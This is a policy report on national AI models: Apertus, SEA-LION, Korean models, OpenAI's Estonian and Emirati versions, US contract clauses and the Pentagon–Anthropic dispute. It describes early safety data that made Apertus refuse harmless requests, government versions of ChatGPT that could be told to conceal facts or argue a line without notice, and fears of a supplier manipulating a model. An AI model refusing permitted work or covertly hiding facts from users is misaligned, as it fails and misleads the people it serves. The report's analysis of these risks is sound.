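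The Apertus team publishes the weights, training data, code and methods under permissive licences. The models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell them, though users must accept an acceptable use policy before downloading. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) compared the summaries of training data that EU law requires from developers and gave Apertus the highest marks, 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. If an Estonian official finds a slanted answer in Apertus, a researcher can search the training text for its source, which nobody outside Google or Alibaba can do for Gemini or Qwen.

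Apertus leaves out web pages whose owners have asked AI developers not to collect them, including copies made before the owner objected. Li and colleagues found that the share of English state-media text that came from government-controlled outlets rose when independent publishers began to block collection. Removing those publishers' older pages too could raise that share further, an unwelcome side effect of respecting publishers' wishes. The Apertus data are public, so researchers could measure whether it did.

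Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026. The team continued training the existing models, on 4 trillion more tokens for the small one and 2 trillion for the large one. Apertus can now take images and sound as input and handle texts of up to 262,144 tokens, four times as long as before. It also has an optional mode in which it reasons before answering, which raised the small model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points.

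Unlike most developers, the Apertus team also published its model's behaviour policy, the Apertus charter, with the first models. The researchers describe their work as guided by Swiss and European ethical and regulatory standards. Anyone can compare the model's answers with the charter, but it reflects the research team's view of good behaviour and has no legal force.

For version 1.5, the team trained the charter into the small model as the last step of post-training:

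1. Apertus writes an answer to a prompt.
2. A second model, the judge, reads the answer together with the charter and comments on how the answer could follow the charter more closely.
3. The team adds these comments to the prompt and calculates how likely Apertus would now be to choose each word of its first answer. Words that conflict with the comments become less likely.
4. The team trains Apertus to produce these new probabilities when it sees the original prompt alone.

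Apertus thus learns to answer as it would if it had been given the criticism. The team used only 8,354 prompts, all on safety questions where values matter, and kept this step short to avoid damaging the model's other skills.

The team released the large model without this step because it had made the model's mathematics worse in early trials. After the release, the researchers traced the fault to an inconsistent setting in the software that splits text into tokens. Once that was corrected, training on the charter did little harm but raised the large model's charter score by only 2.4%. A ministry that chose the large model for its greater ability would therefore get the version with less training on the charter.

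An earlier stage, in which the team trained both models to prefer answers that a judge rated highly for general qualities, chiefly helpfulness, had far more effect on the charter scores. The small model's score rose by 22.5 points and the large one's by 21.3, although the judge was not applying the charter. The most likely reason is that much of the charter describes qualities that any developer would want. If so, a high charter score is evidence that a model behaves well, but only weak evidence that it is distinctively Swiss.

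### Foreign models in Swiss post-training

Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese model from Alibaba, was the judge that commented on Apertus's answers, with the Swiss charter in its prompt. It also rated the answers in the preference stage. For the large Apertus model, another Qwen model had first scored answers from a pool of 24 models for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following.

Foreign models also wrote many of Apertus's training examples. Xu and colleagues list the Chinese models Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax, along with Google's Gemma, as sources of worked reasoning in mathematics and instruction following. The team had planned to use an existing set of safety examples, but these made the model refuse harmless requests and sometimes answer dangerous ones, so an OpenAI model wrote new answers and a Qwen model checked them. Apertus's refusals therefore partly reflect an American company's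 judgment, reviewed by a Chinese company's model.

One set of conversations came from EuroLLM, a European model, and some of the answers contained EuroLLM's name. To keep Apertus from introducing itself as another model, the team had OpenAI, MiniMax and Qwen models write new answers. Names are easy to search for, but a habit of describing Taiwan in a particular way would be much harder to spot among the 3.7 million text examples in the set.

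The mathematics examples are probably a minor concern. In CTGT's experiment, censorship did not spread through finance problems to a model with different starting weights, and Apertus has its own starting weights. The judge, Qwen, deserves more attention because it directly influences answers about values. If Qwen did not flag an evasive answer about Xinjiang, its comments would not help Apertus improve that answer. Few of the 8,354 prompts are likely to concern China, so the effect may be small. The team has published its code and the source of its prompts, so another university could repeat this step with a different judge and compare the two models' answers.

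Apertus 1.0 would easily have met South Korea's requirement for weights trained from scratch. Version 1.5 used foreign models to write example answers and judge others, which shows how much foreign influence that rule allows. A Swiss team could remove this influence by paying people to write and rate the answers, but Apertus needed ratings for about 240,000 prompts, with 8 or 12 answers to each.

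### SEA-LION's change of base model

AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, built SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network) with funding from the National Research Foundation. SEA-LION covers 11 languages, including Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Tamil and Khmer, which most developers neglect. William Tjhi, AI Singapore's head of artificial intelligence, said that the world's language models had developed around the American West Coast and China and reflected the worldviews of both, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*.

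AI Singapore nevertheless builds on those models. The third generation of SEA-LION had one version based on Meta's Llama and another on Google's Gemma, both American models. TechNode (2025) reported in November that the programme had replaced Meta's models with Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes a fourth-generation version built on Gemma 3, so the programme has kept Google's models as well.

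AI Singapore probably chose Qwen3-32B for practical reasons. Alibaba had trained the model on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, so it already had some ability in the region's languages, and the company offered technical support. AI Singapore had chosen Gemma earlier on similar grounds. Tjhi explained that Gemma's tokeniser, the software that splits text into pieces for the model to process, worked better on South-East Asian languages than others did. Splitting a Thai sentence into fewer pieces makes a model cheaper to run and usually easier to train. Alibaba Cloud also advertises that the finished Qwen version runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which would help users in poorer countries, though the Gemma version also runs on such a laptop.

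The new version was trained on over 100 billion tokens of text in South-East Asian languages, about 0.3% of the amount Qwen had already been trained on. AI Singapore contributed regional data and evaluated the model. On SEA-HELM, a benchmark for the region's languages, the Qwen version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. The Gemma version ranked fourth of 55 overall and first for Tamil and Filipino. The two rankings come from the suppliers' announcements and may date from different weeks, but both suggest that a modest amount of regional training can make a small model perform well in the region's languages.

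A newer version, described in AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, starts from Qwen3.6-27B and keeps its tokeniser. AI Singapore post-trained it in English and regional languages, using distillation, in which a model learns to match another model's probabilities for the next word, and merging, which combines the weights of several models. If post-training was the only change, AI Singapore altered this model less deeply than it did the previous one, and more of the effects of Alibaba's training may remain.

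A good score on SEA-HELM does not show whether a model has inherited political controls. A model can write excellent Vietnamese and still repeat Beijing's position on the South China Sea, where Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia have competing claims. AI Singapore has good reason to check for these controls, because training in Japanese did not remove Beijing's positions from Abeja's model and many Singaporeans speak Chinese.

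A tester could check this fairly easily by putting the same questions, in all 11 languages, to Qwen3.6-27B and to the SEA-LION version built on it. The differences between their answers would show what AI Singapore's training had changed. Putting the same questions to the Gemma-based version would help separate Alibaba's influence from the effect of each language.

### Decisions at home and parts from abroad

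| | South Korea | Switzerland | Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builder | Competing companies | Public universities and supercomputing centre | National AI programme |
| Starting weights | Own | Own | Alibaba's or Google's |
| Recent model size | 688 billion parameters (A.X K2) | 8 billion and 70 billion | 27 billion (Qwen version) |
| Release | Open source, as a condition of the contest | Apache 2.0, with data and code | Open weights |
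| Behaviour rules | Each company sets its own | A public charter | AI Singapore sets what it retrains; the rest comes from the base |
| Reported standing | Remaining teams reach at most 79% of the leader's score on an international index | 8B leads fully open models of its size in knowledge and following instructions | First in its size class on a regional test (2025 version) |

Of the three countries, Switzerland has the most control over its model's behaviour and can show others how it achieved this. South Korea has the same technical freedom but relies on private companies to use it. The contest's main scoring categories did not include answers on history or territory, so the government could end up having paid for a Korean model that still describes Dokdo as disputed. This seems unlikely, since Kim and Kim tested an earlier Korean model and found that its answers mostly supported Korea's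 position, but the contest gave the companies little reason to make sure of this.

Singapore makes fewer of the decisions about its models but can change supplier more easily. AI Singapore has used models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, so it has the data and tests to move to another base model when a better or safer one appears. If a US order or a Chinese ban stopped new releases, it would still have at least one other source. But each base model has different values, so AI Singapore would have to repeat any political tests after every change.

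All three countries depend on foreign chips. The Korean contest and the Alps supercomputer both use Nvidia processors, and exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore, among other countries, have needed a US licence since November. Kan and colleagues consider the Korean chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI well behind Nvidia, though Upstage is working with FuriosaAI to run its models on Korean hardware. South Korea has an advantage that few dependent countries share, because Nvidia relies heavily on memory chips from the Korean company SK Hynix. In Hirschman's terms, a break in trade would hurt both sides, which makes a threat to cut off South Korea's supply of processors less credible. Switzerland and Singapore have no obvious equivalent.

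### Adoption of weaker models

Critics object that people will not use a national model if a better one is available. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects that if South Korea's own planned frontier model succeeds, companies and public bodies will choose it over the models from the contest. The argument applies at least as well to ChatGPT and Claude, which already exist.

The evidence on use is thin and mixed. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year and found some real uses, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. Downloads are weak evidence of actual use. Better evidence comes from the canton of Ticino, which adapted Apertus for its own translation work, according to the project's website (Swiss AI Initiative, *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*). Since September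 the researchers have had access to feedback volunteered by users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton, according to *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (Netzwoche, 2026). Commercial developers have long had plenty of such feedback, and its absence may be one reason why a university model is less pleasant to use.

In South Korea, the ministry credited SK Telecom with large-scale commercial use of its model and Upstage with bringing its own to the web portal Daum. Companies that lost the contest have also found customers. 남 (2026), in *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*, reports that they are expanding into defence, shipbuilding and robotics. In September the government chose a group led by Naver to build a national model for cyber security (The Korea Times, 2026), eight months after rejecting Naver's general model as not independent enough.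 These are signs of demand, but not a measure of how many people or agencies have replaced a foreign model with a Korean one.

Bae replies to the critics that industry does not always need the most powerful model, and that cost, speed, security and specialised knowledge also matter. Ticino's translation work supports his argument, since a model's ability to prove theorems adds little when the canton uses it to translate official letters. The argument is weaker for work such as cyber defence, where attackers may have the best models available. South Korea has in effect conceded this by assigning its frontier project to respond to cyber threats.

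A national model can also serve as a reserve. If the June 2026 order had covered every American model, Swiss offices could have turned to Apertus for simple tasks, provided they had machines ready and had practised the switch. A small model is easier to keep ready because it needs fewer chips. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the large Apertus takes up about 35 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while A.X K2 takes up 344 gigabytes and needs at least five.

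A national model kept in reserve does not reduce behaviour risk, because people keep reading the foreign model's answers. The government would have to get people to use its own model every day, and many will not choose it themselves.

Governments and companies can instead build the model into services people already use. Daum's users get Upstage's model without having to compare it with ChatGPT, and a ministry could do the same on a public services portal, as Ukraine did with Gemini. The ministry would then be responsible for the model's mistakes as well as its values. Before switching, it should test both the national model and the foreign one on a few hundred real questions from citizens and count the wrong answers. If the national model gets many more wrong, the ministry could start with a narrow task, as Ticino did with translation.

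## OpenAI's national versions for the United Arab Emirates and Estonia

A government that cannot afford to build a leading model can ask a foreign company to adapt one. OpenAI has offered this since 2025 through its OpenAI for Countries programme. Estonia, an early partner, wants a version of ChatGPT that helps students with the Estonian curriculum. The government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), another early partner, reportedly wants one that writes in the local dialect and keeps to the monarchy's political line.

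### OpenAI's rules for local versions

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) sets out how far the company may adapt its AI to a country. It builds on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public behaviour policy. A local version may use a country's language and accents, follow its laws, and reflect its "cultural norms and values". In schools, it may also follow the local curriculum and teaching methods.

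OpenAI makes six promises about what will stay the same. Three cover every use of its models, including versions for governments, and the other three cover only its own consumer products, mainly ChatGPT.

| OpenAI's promise | ChatGPT for consumers | Versions run by a government or other organisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No enabling of severe harms, such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance | Applies | Applies |
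| No use for large-scale or targeted manipulation or exclusion, or to erode participation in civic processes | Applies | Applies |
| Protection of people's privacy | Applies | Applies |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | Applies | Encouraged |
| Local versions may change language and tone, but not the substance or balance of facts | Applies | Encouraged |
| Each answer shows what type of content the law has removed and why, and identifies anything added | Applies | Encouraged |

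The weaker terms in the last column come from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models, and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the consumer promises. It does not require this, because the promises "may not make sense in all cases", and it notes that anyone can still use the consumer ChatGPT. Estonian schools use ChatGPT Edu, a version for educational institutions, so the weaker terms probably apply to Estonian students as well as Emirati officials.

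OpenAI promises that if a law forces it to leave something out of an answer, ChatGPT will tell the user so in that same answer, but will not reveal what was left out. In the tests of Chinese models, by contrast, answers often left out essential facts without indicating that anything was missing.

The promise about the balance of facts is harder to interpret. In February, OpenAI said without qualification that local versions cannot change that balance, but it had already made an exception for "legal compliance" in the Model Spec. The exception presumably still holds, because OpenAI could not keep its promise where a law bans one side of an argument. Users would then get an unbalanced answer with a notice attached.

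### The Emirati and Estonian pilots

On the day OpenAI published its policy, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was working with G42, an Emirati AI conglomerate, on a ChatGPT for the UAE government. People familiar with the project expected it to write fluent Emirati Arabic and possibly to restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is the weakest claim in the report, since it comes from one unnamed person and describes what the customer hoped for. OpenAI officials confirmed only that the version was for government use.

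OpenAI makes local versions through post-training, because training a separate model for each country would cost too much. It planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE alongside the government's version.

Amrani (2026), in a blog post that quotes Albergotti's article, found it odd that the UAE did not rely on its own models. The likely reason is that OpenAI's models are better. The China Media Project had already found political controls in an Emirati university's model, so Emirati developers did not need OpenAI's help to add them.

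Estonia's pilot is part of AI Leap, a national programme for schools. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the programme gave every upper secondary teacher free access to premium AI tools from August 2025, well before students got theirs. The students' app, ITI, answers briefly and only in Estonian, except in language lessons. It asks students to explain their reasoning and helps them catch their own mistakes. *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes* (Fàbregas Gomis, 2026) describes Estonia's tool as a ChatGPT that asks questions.

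Estonia insisted that nobody use students' conversations to train the underlying model, and that the app recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the student to Estonian support services. The second condition governs the app's behaviour, and a foreign company would be unlikely to meet it without knowing which local services exist.

### What OpenAI has delivered since February

Estonian students can already use their version. ChatGPT Edu reaches more than 20,000 of them and 4,600 teachers, according to OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries*. AI Leap is extending to vocational schools this school year, and its head said every vocational school he knew of had wanted to join, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026).

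The students have been less enthusiastic than the school heads. In the first year, they gave ITI 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on AI in schools. Its net promoter score, the share of users who would warmly recommend it minus the share who would not, was −27.5. Only 182 students answered, less than 1% of those with access to ChatGPT Edu, so the scores may not be typical. ITI also answers homework questions with more questions, which was bound to annoy some students even if they learned more from it.

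OpenAI's report contains no measurements of learning, but it advises governments to commission independent evaluations that the supplier cannot veto. It also warns them not to treat usage or satisfaction as proof that students are learning.

Access also varied widely between schools. A participant in AI Leap's student programme interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five upper secondary schools between February and April. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) reports that people in some schools did not know how to create an account.

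In the UAE, OpenAI has delivered administrative tools rather than a chatbot with a political line. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that the emirate of Abu Dhabi announced on 2 November. Under one, OpenAI's models check applications for permits and certificates against government rules that officials have put into a form AI systems can read. The first pilot, on food imports, is running. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. According to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), an Abu Dhabi official said the partnership had begun early in the year. That is about when Albergotti reported the talks.

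Such a system leaves little room for political slant, because an official can compare each result with the written rule. Another agreement matters more for people's opinions, because under it Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools. Nobody appears to have announced the specialised government ChatGPT or published the instructions that any Emirati version follows. OpenAI may have dropped the political line, or may never have agreed to it. It may also have delivered such a version without announcing it, since its published rules do not require it to disclose a government customer's settings to the public.

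### A banned subject in two versions of ChatGPT

Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. A citizen of such a country might ask the global ChatGPT how other countries came to recognise same-sex marriage.

OpenAI must first decide whether the law requires it to leave anything out. A ban on promotion might not cover a factual account of foreign laws, so the citizen would get a full answer if OpenAI read the law narrowly. A company worried about its local business might read it more broadly. OpenAI does not explain in its published rules who interprets the law, whether a court must have ruled, or whether a phone call from a ministry is enough.

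If OpenAI decides that the law applies, ChatGPT should answer as fully as the law allows and add a notice, which might say that the answer leaves out arguments for same-sex marriage because local law prohibits them. The citizen would then know roughly what to look for elsewhere. Albergotti describes a blunter result, in which ChatGPT replies that the request itself violates the country's law. That would be worse for the citizen, who might conclude that asking was an offence and stop asking.

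Now suppose that the citizen asks the same question on a public services portal that runs on a government version. (The Emirati version may be for officials only, but Ukraine's Diia.AI shows that governments do put foreign models in front of the public.) The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation
2. System rules and messages, which only OpenAI can set
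3. Developer instructions, from whoever builds a service on the model, in this case the ministry
4. User instructions, along with default rules that a user or developer can explicitly override
5. Guidelines, which even the context of a conversation can override

The rules that would help this citizen rank near the bottom. OpenAI's rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, although the company gives refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square as an example of a violation. The rules on objectivity and not lying are at the fourth level, so the ministry can override both with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action. The model does so when a user asks for its opinion, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know why. A ministry could likewise tell the model to argue for its position on same-sex marriage.

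The Model Spec also forbids the model to steer users towards "an agenda of its own", including by hiding relevant facts. This rule may not cover a ministry's agenda, which is not the model's own. The ministry would not have to show users a notice either, since OpenAI only encourages organisations to provide one.

The citizen's only remaining protections are the promises that cover every deployment and OpenAI's usage policies, which ban some kinds of deliberate deception. OpenAI could decide that concealing facts from a whole population is large-scale manipulation, or it could treat the ministry's instruction as ordinary customisation, because it allows developers "broad latitude". It has not published a threshold, so whether a government version may conceal facts from citizens depends on OpenAI's judgement in each case.

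A political line added in post-training would be even harder to detect than a written instruction, because an auditor would have no text to read. OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. That promise would not cover the reported Emirati version, because that version is for a government and OpenAI would adapt it through post-training.

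A suspicious citizen could ask the national version and the global ChatGPT the same question. If only the global version showed a notice, the citizen would see what the ministry had hidden. But most people who use a government portal to renew a permit have no reason to check its answers elsewhere, and the test works only while the global version remains available.

### Local settings and foreign control

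As a response to dependence, a national version of ChatGPT mainly makes the model fit the country better. Estonia got a tutor that follows its teaching methods, at far less cost than training a model. The UAE also gained some control over where its data go. Business and education customers there have been able to store data in the country since November 2025, according to The National (2025), and the computing for Abu Dhabi's permit checks runs in Emirati data centres. But OpenAI operates the service used for those checks, and none of the agreements is known to let the UAE open or alter the model's weights.

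Access still depends on the United States. OpenAI says it works with US export-control officials on its international partnerships, and that partner countries commit to invest in its American data centres. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company agreed in June 2026 to give the US government a preview of its latest models. A dispute in Washington could therefore also delay the next Estonian version.

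OpenAI also keeps control of the rules. Any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff approves the final text. Outsiders can send feedback, but no partner government has a vote. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026. A September 2025 revision placed the root rules above OpenAI's own system messages in the order of authority. A December 2025 revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which presumably affect many of the Estonian students. The principles seem sensible, but a company in San Francisco decided how a chatbot should talk to Estonian teenagers about self-harm, and it could change those principles next year. The changes listed for August 2026 do not concern local versions.

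OpenAI can change the model without changing the rules. It withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026 and automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. Versions for schools may follow a different timetable. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and it has released a set of test scenarios for measuring how well they do. A ministry could translate these scenarios and run them after every update.

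Estonia has examined these risks more openly than most countries. AI Leap commissioned an independent assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which finished it in June 2026. The 12 risks it lists include a price rise, a failure of the service, and "value drift", the possibility that an app controlled by a foreign company conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. The assessment also warns that an app built with Estonian skills and infrastructure might be worse and less secure than one based on a foreign cloud service. It does not claim to have observed any of these harms in ITI. Estonia's foreign intelligence service has already tested DeepSeek with political questions, and putting the same questions to ITI would be an easy way to look for value drift.

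### Whose values a national version serves

A country's government and its citizens may want different things from a model. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser. Political parties are illegal in the UAE, so citizens cannot vote out the people who would set a chatbot's political line. An Emirati asking about a jailed critic might get a more honest answer from an unadapted American model. For that person, national control would replace foreign influence with influence from their own government, which has more power to punish them.

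One reply is that OpenAI has no better mandate. Emiratis didn't elect its staff either, and the Model Spec contains many moral choices. By default, the model should call slavery wrong but take no side on euthanasia, and OpenAI admits its neutrality on some subjects may be controversial. The company says it does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If it refused every local change, people everywhere would get the moral defaults of one American company.

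This reply is right about the mandate, but it does not justify helping a government to conceal facts. OpenAI can respect a country's right to make its own laws and still tell users when an answer leaves something out because of those laws. It can give this notice without taking a side on same-sex marriage or the monarchy, and the notice lets citizens judge the restriction for themselves. OpenAI has already accepted this principle for consumers, and extending it to government versions that the public can use would close the largest gap in its rules.

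The likely commercial objection to the notices is that a government that disliked them could turn to its own models or to Chinese open weights, which come with none of OpenAI's promises. But the UAE wanted ChatGPT even though it already had models of its own, which gives OpenAI some bargaining power. Emirati investment weakens that power. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti reported that the UAE might be important again as OpenAI sought another $50 billion.

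OpenAI has also set itself a higher standard than commerce requires. Its executive Chris Lehane said that the world would have to choose between "democratic AI and autocratic" AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* (2025) presented the Emirates as the first partner in a programme "rooted in democratic values". A government chatbot that promoted the monarchy's views without disclosure would be very hard to reconcile with that description.

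Estonia's government has a much stronger claim to decide what its schools' chatbot does, because voters can replace the government and the press can criticise it. Its choices may still disadvantage some citizens, such as Russian speakers. ITI's Estonian-only rule fits the state's policy of moving all schools to teaching in Estonian, and it may spare students the less firm answers on Ukraine that models give in Russian. But a Russian-speaking student stuck on a physics problem has to switch from the school's app to the ordinary ChatGPT for an explanation in their first language.

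## Contracts that promise how a model will behave

OpenAI can change its rules for local versions at any time, because they are published policy and not a contract. A government could instead ask for a contract clause that states how a model must behave and what the supplier owes if it does not. The US government has probably gone furthest towards writing such clauses, and it is writing them for the same companies that supply most dependent countries.

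### The December 2025 memorandum on "unbiased AI"

The July 2025 order against "woke AI" left the details to the White House budget office. That December, the office's director issued the memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told federal agencies to write the order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into every new contract for a language model. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems and expires after two years unless the office renews it.

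An agency must ask every supplier for four things:

- the policy that states acceptable and unacceptable uses of the model
- the developer's summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, or of the data or the wider system
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Large developers already publish most of this, so meeting the minimum takes them almost no extra work. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of the supplier's own tests for bias. It can ask which training took place outside the United States, and whether the supplier changed the model to comply with another government's rules. A dependent country could similarly ask an American supplier what it had changed to satisfy the US government.

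The memorandum's main remedy is termination. Agencies should state in the contract that the requirements are "material to eligibility and payment", which helps them end the contract for default if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. But the memorandum sets no test or pass mark for deciding whether a model has violated the principles. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency that buys through a reseller also depends on the developer's willingness to share information. Many ministries in other countries would face the same problem, since they buy models through a cloud company.

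### A draft clause with notice periods and tests

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, proposed much more exact terms in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would override the supplier's standard terms. Before replacing a model, the supplier would have to make a reasonable effort to offer the old and new versions side by side, for 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. The supplier would also have seven days to report any change it found had materially increased bias or weakened safeguards. That period would start when the supplier identifies the problem, so an agency might use the altered model for weeks before hearing about it.

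The government could run its own automated tests on the working system at any time and keep the questions secret. This is a stronger check than reading the supplier's results, because a company cannot train a model to pass a test it has never seen. If the model performed badly, the government could stop using it until the supplier fixed the problem. If the government ended the contract because the supplier had violated the neutrality principles, the supplier would have to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system.

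The draft also gives agencies a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and bars the system from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. It states that this does not require anyone to retrain the model. A supplier would apparently have to switch off a filter that enforced its own policy, but could keep a refusal the model had learned in training.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) attributes the revisions to substantial pushback from industry. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that the clause's new title mentions only the safeguarding of data within large language models. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the revised clause applies only where a language model processes government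 data, but its obligations are more detailed and enforceable than before. The clause was still a draft in August, when CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, complained that it departed from common commercial practice.

### What a smaller state could obtain

A smaller state could get the documents easily and the notices fairly easily. A supplier that already has to tell the US government about a change in its model could send the same notice to Estonia with little extra work. A ministry could therefore ask for every notice about the model that the US government gets, at the same time. It can also run its own tests on a hosted model without special rights, as long as the supplier's terms allow a large number of automated questions.

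The financial remedies are harder to get. A supplier accepts liability to the US government because it wants a very large customer, and even then American contractors resisted doing so. Estonia's main leverage is a programme with roughly 25,000 users. The promises it obtained, on students' data and local support services, were easy for OpenAI to grant. Several European countries buying together could ask for more, but they would first have to agree on what they wanted.

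Some of the American terms make no sense for a dependent country. The March draft bans foreign AI systems, including foreign components, and a small state that copied this rule would have almost nothing left to buy. Neutrality clauses from different countries can also conflict. If South Korea required a model to describe Dokdo as Korean and Japan required it to describe the islands as Japanese, the supplier would need two versions or two sets of instructions. The March draft would also require a supplier to tell the US agency if it had modified the agency's system to comply with another government's rules, so a company might be reluctant to build a foreign government's requirements into a model it also sells to the US government.

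### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government also had a contract with limits that the supplier, Anthropic, had written, and the two sides disagreed over them in early 2026. The fullest account of the facts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

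That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing laws were not written with AI-enabled surveillance in mind. Pentagon officials answered that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" wording.

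An incident during a military operation made the officials more suspicious. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about its use of Claude, and a senior official took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

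On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the Pentagon could have let the contract wind down in the usual way. The Pentagon instead used a rarely invoked supply-chain law and an older one.

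### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court. A California judge ruled for the company on 27 August. The older law covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The judge found that Anthropic posed no such risk and that the government had punished it for constitutionally protected public criticism. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

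The technical evidence in this case matters to any government that wants a guarantee of how a model will behave. Once Anthropic had handed a finished model to the Pentagon or its contractors, it could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The model stayed the same until the Pentagon replaced it with a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested first. Anthropic's two restrictions were therefore contractual only, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

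The federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless upheld the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The newer law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person's motives are irrelevant. Judge Gregory Katsas said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but said that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

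Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" in this law means something deceptive and subversive, because it appears beside words like "sabotage". She added that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and warned that whichever company replaced it would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon's position and argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which nobody disputed the Pentagon had the right to do, but a weaker reason to tell every contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers gave up much of that ban in court. They said that the first designation did not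 stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley.

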